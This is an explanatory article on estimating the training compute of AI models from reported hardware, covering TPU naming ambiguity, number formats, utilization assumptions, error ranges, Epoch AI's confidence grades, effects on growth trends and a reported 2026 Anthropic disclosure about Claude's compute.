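| Board (4 chips) | 184 | 64 GB | 492 | 128 GB |

The v3 chip figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, and the memory of its board from TOP500's *Google offers glimpse of third generation TPU processor*. At launch Google rated the boards slightly lower, at 180 TFLOP/s for the v2 (Oh, 2018, *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform*) and 420 for the v3 (Tom's Hardware). News reports often confuse board and chip figures. SiliconANGLE, for example, uses the v3 board's 420 trillion operations per second in a comparison of chips.

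The number in a Google TPU product name is the number of cores. A "v3-8" has eight cores, or four chips, yet Google Cloud's instructions refer to it as "a single v3 TPU". Epoch AI's documentation gives the example of "128 TPUv3 instances" running for two days, which Epoch interprets as 128 chips, or 256 chip-days. The total would be 1,024 chip-days if each instance were a v3-8, and 128 if the phrase referred to a single v3-128.

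The language model XLNet shows how much can depend on the unit. Its authors reported 2.5 days on "512 TPU v3 chips". Some readers priced each chip as a whole board, at 8 dollars an hour, and arrived at about $250,000. Synced (2019) pointed out that 512 chips are 128 boards, which cost $61,440, and quoted the Google researcher James Bradbury, who thought the authors might even have meant cores, at $30,720. At 30% utilization, the compute would be:

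| Reading of "512" | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cores | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| Chips | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| Boards | 1.6 × 10²² |

The authors wrote "chips", so the middle row fits best. When a paper says only "TPUs", the memory per unit can show whether it means chips or cores, if the generation is known. 16 GB is the memory of a whole chip on the v2 but of a single core on the v3. Newer TPUs have the same problem. Each chip on Google's Ironwood appears to software as two devices, according to ML Hyperpolyglot's *Accelerators*.

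Some hardware names refer to several products. This hardly matters for "A100" or "V100", but it does for "Titan X", because NVIDIA sold one card under that name in 2015, with an FP32 peak between 6 and 7 TFLOP/s, and another in 2016, with a peak of about 11 TFLOP/s.

### Filling in hardware for hundreds or thousands of models

Researchers who study many models at once can't investigate each one, so they need rules for handling missing hardware details. In *How Green Can AI Be?*, Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024) estimated the environmental impact of training models in Epoch AI's database. Of 825 models, 244 had a named chip, and only 107 of those also had a training time and a number of chips. They didn't guess missing chips. When a name could refer to several cards, they used the most plausible one for the main estimate and the others for a range. They left out five models trained on several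 kinds of chip because nobody could tell how much of the training ran on each.

For models with a known chip and training compute but no reported chip-time, they estimated chip-time by dividing the FLOP by the chip's highest peak throughput in any number format. They then corrected the estimates using 87 models with reported chip-time. The best fit corresponds to a constant utilization of about 27% and explains 98% of the variation. Its support for the customary 30% is partly circular, because Epoch AI had calculated some of the FLOP figures from chip-time and an assumed utilization.

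*Hugging Carbon* does guess. It covers 5,227 popular models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, of which 18% name a GPU type, 8% give the number of devices and 3% give the running time. A language model extracted these details from the model pages, and five people checked a sample. If the GPU is unknown, the study assumes an A100, and if the TPU generation is unknown, a TPU v3. Combining its peaks with its assumed utilizations gives the effective speed of each chip:

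| Chip | Peak in TFLOP/s | Utilization | Effective TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 65 | 20% | 13 |
| V100 | 125 | 25% | 31 |
| A100 (the default) | 312 | 35% | 109 |
| H100 | 989 | 45% | 445 |

Applying this default to the hardware method would overestimate the compute of a V100 run by a factor of 3.5 and underestimate that of an H100 run by a factor of 4.1. A default that changed with the year would be more accurate.

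*Hugging Carbon* tested its rules by hiding information about well-documented models and re-estimating their emissions. With the total FLOP still known, half of the estimates were within 57% of the original value and 90% were within 120%. With only the number of parameters known, those limits rose to 99% and 192%. The estimates kept the GPU family, so the test provides little evidence about the error from guessing the chip. The error measure is also lenient, since an estimate of almost zero would be wrong by just under 100%.

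The language-processing study shows that even reported hardware is hard to extract. Two people who independently read the same 120 papers agreed on the GPU model in 91% of cases and on the number of GPUs in 87.5%. A language model then processed all 13,921 papers. On a measure that penalises both omissions and false finds, it scored 0.93 out of 1 for finding GPU names and 0.88 for getting both the name and the number right. The researchers had removed introductions and related-work sections so that the model wouldn't pick up chips used in other people's experiments.

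The study's rules for unclear cases are conservative. It left "80GB GPU" unresolved because several products have that much memory, though someone studying a single paper from 2021 could safely read it as an A100. When a paper named a GPU but did not say how many were used, the study recorded one. That is a sensible minimum for comparing papers, but it would make a training compute estimate eight times too low if the model was trained on a standard eight-GPU server. The study did not try to estimate training compute. In a sample of 240 papers that reported GPU use, only 38% gave any indication of how much the GPUs ran, such as hours, number of runs or tokens processed.

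### Computers before GPUs

Before 2012, researchers rarely trained neural networks on GPUs. OpenAI assumed a utilization of 17% for CPUs, the ordinary processors of a computer, based on its own experience. This is about half the figure it used for GPUs.

Part of the reason for the low figure is that a modern CPU reaches its peak only with vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Intel's Xeon E5-2670 of 2012 has eight cores running at 2.6 billion cycles per second. In each cycle, a core can add eight pairs of FP32 numbers and multiply eight more, which makes 16 FLOP:

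8 cores × 16 FLOP × 2.6 × 10⁹ cycles per second = 333 billion FLOP/s

A program that handles one pair at a time can't exceed an eighth of that, or 12.5%.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the standard for scientific software, the same instructions process half as many numbers, so the peak is 166 billion FLOP/s. Many older processors had no vector instructions and ran 64-bit arithmetic nearly as fast as 32-bit. If a paper omits the number format, the estimate of a CPU's peak can therefore be off by at most about a factor of two, compared with a factor of eight for a V100.

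An unnamed computer is a much bigger problem. In 1989, a personal computer with a maths coprocessor ran at perhaps 100,000 FLOP/s, while one processor of a Cray Y-MP supercomputer peaked at 333 million, so no average for the year could represent both. For models from before 2012, OpenAI therefore reimplemented the models when it could and used software to count their operations. It aimed only for the right order of magnitude, since many of the old papers give few details about the computer.

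A network that Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes allows both methods. It has 64,660 connections, and the researchers showed it 7,291 images 23 times each. The count is

64,660 × 2 × 3 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Using the 9,760 parameters instead of the connections would make the result 6.6 times too low, because the network is convolutional.

Training took about three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, which ran at roughly a million FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic on Linpack, a standard benchmark. At 17% utilization, the hardware method gives

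3 × 86,400 seconds × 10⁶ FLOP/s × 0.17 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The two results differ by a factor of 1.5, but the inputs are too uncertain to expect such close agreement. A benchmark speed is already below the processor's peak, so taking only 17% of it may make the estimate too low. Using the full benchmark speed gives 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which is four times the count but still within an order of magnitude of it.

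### Integer arithmetic in AlphaZero

Some training runs include a lot of work that isn't floating-point. The clearest example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind's 2018 paper in *Science* reports that 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the games, while 16 second-generation TPUs trained the network on them. Training the chess version took about nine hours.

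The first TPU multiplies 8-bit integers, at up to 92 trillion operations per second. Such integers are adequate for inference, which means running a trained network, and Google used the chip for AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol, according to its Hot Chips slides (2019). Choosing moves in self-play is also inference. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) explains that training needs a wider range of values than 8-bit integers offer, which is why the second-generation TPU uses floating point.

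The training part is possible to count. Most of the network consists of 38 convolutional layers, each of which applies 256 filters to the 64 squares of the board. That takes 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 64 ≈ 38 million multiply-adds per layer, or about 1.5 billion for the whole network. DeepMind trained it for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each:

1.5 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 700,000 × 4,096 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This count also shows that DeepMind used "TPU" to mean a board rather than a single chip. Sixteen chips at 46 TFLOP/s could perform at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in nine hours, so training would have required an impossible 108% utilization. With sixteen boards at 180 TFLOP/s, the required utilization falls to 28%, which is ordinary.

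For self-play, the hardware method at 30% utilization gives

5,000 × 92 × 10¹² × 32,400 seconds × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10²¹ integer operations

The 30% is a guess, and the chip runs at half or a quarter of its peak speed if some of the numbers have 16 bits. Self-play would take about 170 times as many operations as training at full speed, and still more than 40 times as many at a quarter of that speed. The total therefore depends far more on whether integer operations count than on any uncertainty about the chips. Counting them like any others, as Epoch AI does for older models, gives about 4.5 × 10²¹ operations, while counting only floating-point operations gives 2.6 × 10¹⁹ and leaves out the games from which the program learned.

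## How large the resulting error is

When the available clues don't settle the number format, an estimator can calculate the training compute for each plausible format and combine the results. Suppose a 2019 paper reports only that training took ten days on one V100, which is 864,000 chip-seconds. The estimator calculates the compute for FP32 and for tensor-core FP16, using a suitable utilization for each, and weights each result by how likely the format seems. For that year, the adoption curve implies a weight of about 0.3 for FP16.

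| Format | Peak in TFLOP/s | Utilization | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 15.7 | 40% | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.7 |
| FP16 on tensor cores | 125 | 25% | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |

The weighted geometric mean is

(5.4 × 10¹⁸)^0.7 × (2.7 × 10¹⁹)^0.3 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The estimator would report this figure with a range of 5.4 × 10¹⁸ to 2.7 × 10¹⁹. FP16 without tensor cores does not need a separate row because its estimate at 40% utilization, 1.1 × 10¹⁹, is within this range.

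The geometric mean is suitable because errors in compute are ratios, so an estimate of half the true value is as wrong as one of twice the true value. The ordinary weighted average, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is better for adding up the compute of many models, but for a single model it leans too far towards the larger result. Neither format would produce the geometric mean of 8.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so anyone interested in this particular model needs both results as well as the mean.

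The weights are rough guesses, but the mean isn't very sensitive to them. Moving 0.1 of the weight from FP32 to FP16 raises the mean by 17%. The choice of utilizations mostly affects the range. With 40% for both formats, the results would be eight times apart instead of five. With the rates measured on ResNet-50 (54% for FP32 and 20% for FP16), they would be three times apart. The mean would be about 1.0 × 10¹⁹ in both cases.

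Utilization adds an error of its own. If the two errors are independent, their spreads combine as

total spread = √(format spread² + utilization spread²)

where each spread is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the estimate. The format contributes ln 5 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.74. If the estimator is 90% sure of the utilization to within a factor of 1.5, it contributes 0.25. The total is 0.78, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 2.2. Learning the exact utilization would only reduce this to 2.1, while learning the format would reduce it to 1.3.

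For a small academic run, the error from guessing utilization may be larger than a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI's guide cites a subjective estimate of 10% utilization for developers who don't "optimize hard". If 10% is as plausible as 40%, not knowing the utilization matters about as much as not knowing the number format.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence grades, each of which stands for a 90% interval. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve.

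| Grade | 90% of errors are within a factor of | Half of errors are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 1.6 |
| Likely | 10 | 2.6 |
| Speculative | 31 | 4.1 |

Epoch AI labels an estimate Confident if the developer reported every input, including the number format. An estimate can also be Confident if Epoch AI had to guess only the utilization, since the usual range of 30–50% is narrow. If more inputs are missing, the label can drop to Likely. Speculative estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities. The GPT-4 estimate is Speculative because the model's training time and hardware are known only from secondhand reports.

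The grade applies to the most uncertain of three entries: training compute, number of parameters and size of the training data. A model with a precise compute figure can therefore have a low grade if the size of its training data is unknown.

Epoch AI's example of a Likely estimate is MedBERT, the week-long V100 run for which the missing number format could change the result fourfold. The chip's FP16 peak is four times as high with tensor cores as without them, but comparing tensor cores with FP32 can give the same factor. The tensor core peak is eight times the FP32 peak, but utilization falls with faster formats. FP32 at 40% utilization gives 6.3 TFLOP/s, and tensor cores at 20% give 25 TFLOP/s. The comparison with FP32 is more useful because it allows for the most likely format for a small project.

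An estimator who picks one of the two formats could be wrong by a factor of four, which fits the Likely grade. The equally weighted geometric mean of the two results is at most a factor of two from either. If the utilization is also wrong by a factor of 1.5, the total error is at most a factor of three, so the combined estimate would just qualify as Confident.

The number format matters much less when the other inputs are very uncertain. Adding an independent uncertainty of a factor of 2 increases a total uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 3.7, but increases a factor of 31 only to 33, with all factors applying in either direction.

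### How well the two methods agree

In 2018 OpenAI published both a hardware estimate and an operation count, in petaflop/s-days, for five projects, and comparing the two shows how large the errors are in practice. The projects were AlexNet, the translation network Seq2Seq, the image classifier VGG, the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, and an architecture search that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. Some of the published figures don't match the factors printed next to them, so the last column gives the ratio recalculated from those factors.

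| Project | Chip | Operation count | Hardware estimate | Hardware ÷ count, as printed | Hardware ÷ count, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | GTX 580 | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Seq2Seq | K20 | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 | 0.72 |
| VGG | Titan Black | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Titan X | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Architecture search | K40 | 22 | 31 | 1.41 | 1.40 |

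The largest discrepancy is in the Seq2Seq count, whose factors multiply to 0.129, not 0.085. VGG's hardware estimate should be 0.101. With or without these corrections, the two methods differ by at most a factor of about 1.4, which is better than the factor of two to three that OpenAI aimed for. The two estimates for Deep Speech 2 agree this closely partly because OpenAI used 50% utilization. With OpenAI's usual 33%, they would have differed by a factor of 1.9.

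These comparisons predate the widespread use of mixed precision, so they can't test a guess about number format. None of the five chips had a 16-bit mode faster than FP32, so OpenAI had only one peak speed to choose from. The factor of 1.4 covers errors in the utilization, the reported training time and the count.

The gaps of at most 1.7 in Epoch AI's 2022 comparison are encouraging, but an estimator can only compare the two methods when a paper reports enough for both. Papers that omit the number format probably omit other details. The gap was wider for Image GPT, whose format Epoch AI had to guess.

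The comparison can also expose large errors in the operation count. A worked example in Epoch AI's guide describes a network that processes sequences of images, each 400 × 400 pixels with five channels. Its first layer slides 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 over each image, two pixels at a time. That produces 200 × 200 × 16 outputs of 125 multiply-adds each, or 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP per image. The guide gives 1.0 × 10¹², which is 6,400 times too high, because the calculation uses the image size instead of the filter size. Correcting this lowers the example's total from 7.9 × 10¹⁸ to 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a factor of about 700. The formula is right in the guide's own table but wrong in the table in Epoch AI's database documentation. No mistake about the number format could cause an error this large, and even a crude hardware estimate would have exposed it.

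### What format errors do to growth trends

To measure how fast training compute grows, researchers usually plot its logarithm against publication date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly growth. Random errors in the compute estimates for individual models make the slope less certain but don't push it up or down on average.

Random format errors make the estimated growth rate only slightly less certain, because models released at the same time already differ widely in training compute. Suppose their true compute scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Adding a random format error with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.1, as in the V100 example, then widens the interval around the growth rate by about 5%.

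Errors that affect only the later models are more serious. Suppose a trend covers ten years and the estimates are correct at the start but four times too high at the end. The yearly growth factor is then too high by

4^(1/10) ≈ 1.15

or 15%. If compute really grew fourfold a year, the trend would show growth of 4.6-fold.

The effect on a fitted line depends on when the error begins and what share of models it affects. If the estimates for all models in the second half of the period are four times too high, the line overstates yearly growth by 23%. If only the last year's estimates are affected, it overstates growth by 8%. If the error gradually builds up to a factor of four but only a fifth of the models have hardware-based estimates, the line overstates growth by about 3%, assuming the other estimates are correct.

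Format errors are unlikely to be purely random, because the rules for guessing the format depend on the date and model size. An estimator who switches from FP32 to FP16 for all V100 runs published after a certain year adds a jump to the data. If many developers switched later, the jump is partly artificial and growth looks too fast. Assuming the fastest format for large company models can inflate the growth of the largest models in the same way. Averaging over the formats with weights that change gradually from year to year avoids the jump.

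The same error affects the estimated growth rate more when the period is short. OpenAI found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, with a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years. If the AlphaGo Zero estimate were four times too high, there would have been two fewer doublings and the doubling time would be 3.8 months, which is still extremely fast growth.

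OpenAI found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Over a period that long, even a tenfold error in the compute estimate at one end would change the yearly growth factor by only about 4%.

An estimator can test a trend by fitting it twice, once with the slowest plausible format for every model whose format is unknown and once with the fastest. If the two slopes are similar, the missing formats don't matter much. To see the effect of getting the date of the switch between formats wrong, the estimator can also use the slow format for early models and the fast one for late models, which gives the steepest slope.

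### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

Outside estimators rarely learn how far off they were. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, gives them a partial check. It contains the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the post also states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

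Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that some of the models had used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN cites a clarification by McCandlish that the limit includes reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining.

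In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov revised an estimate for the Opus 4 series, a line of large Claude models. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Computing power, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
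| Pretraining compute in FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov assumed FP8 because Rubin's advantage in that format suggested that the largest developers were moving to it. Assuming BF16 instead halves the estimated compute for a given number of H100s, and halving the number of H100s halves the estimate again. Together, these changes reduce the estimate fourfold to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in line with the result from parameters and tokens.

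Nesov also now assumes fewer training tokens per parameter, which makes a smaller model consistent with the lower compute. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, which would make Anthropic's profit margins higher than Nesov thinks they are. To bring the margins back down, Nesov lowers the assumed utilization of the chips serving the model from 60–70% to about 40%. That utilization figure isn't used in the hardware calculation for training.

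The disclosure is only weak evidence that Anthropic trained these models in BF16. It gives an upper limit without specifying which models fall below it. Nesov thinks several Opus 4 models probably do, while the larger Mythos and Fable models may not. Even if Nesov's revised total is right, 12,500 H100s running in FP8 would produce the same total as 25,000 running in BF16, given the same time and utilization. Nesov also chose the new values after learning of the limit, so their agreement with it doesn't confirm them.

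The revision shows how one guess can affect a whole series of estimates. Nesov also lowered a forecast for a Claude model expected in 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8 to 1.5 × 10²⁷ in BF16. Both estimates fell about fourfold, so the predicted growth from one model to the other is still about twentyfold. Comparing the old estimates with well-documented models from three years earlier would have been riskier, because a fourfold overestimate at the end of a three-year trend inflates the yearly growth factor by 59%.

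Public estimates of Claude's compute could also have been too high for a reason unrelated to hardware. When a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and compute of models for which both are known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. This method overestimates compute when a developer gets better results than others from the same amount. McCandlish believes Anthropic is such a developer, according to IT之家. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency, but an outsider has to guess that efficiency too.

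Reinforcement learning makes scores even less reliable for estimating compute. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Someone estimating compute from those scores would conclude that the later models used more. Some of that increase would be real, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, but the estimator couldn't tell how much from the scores.
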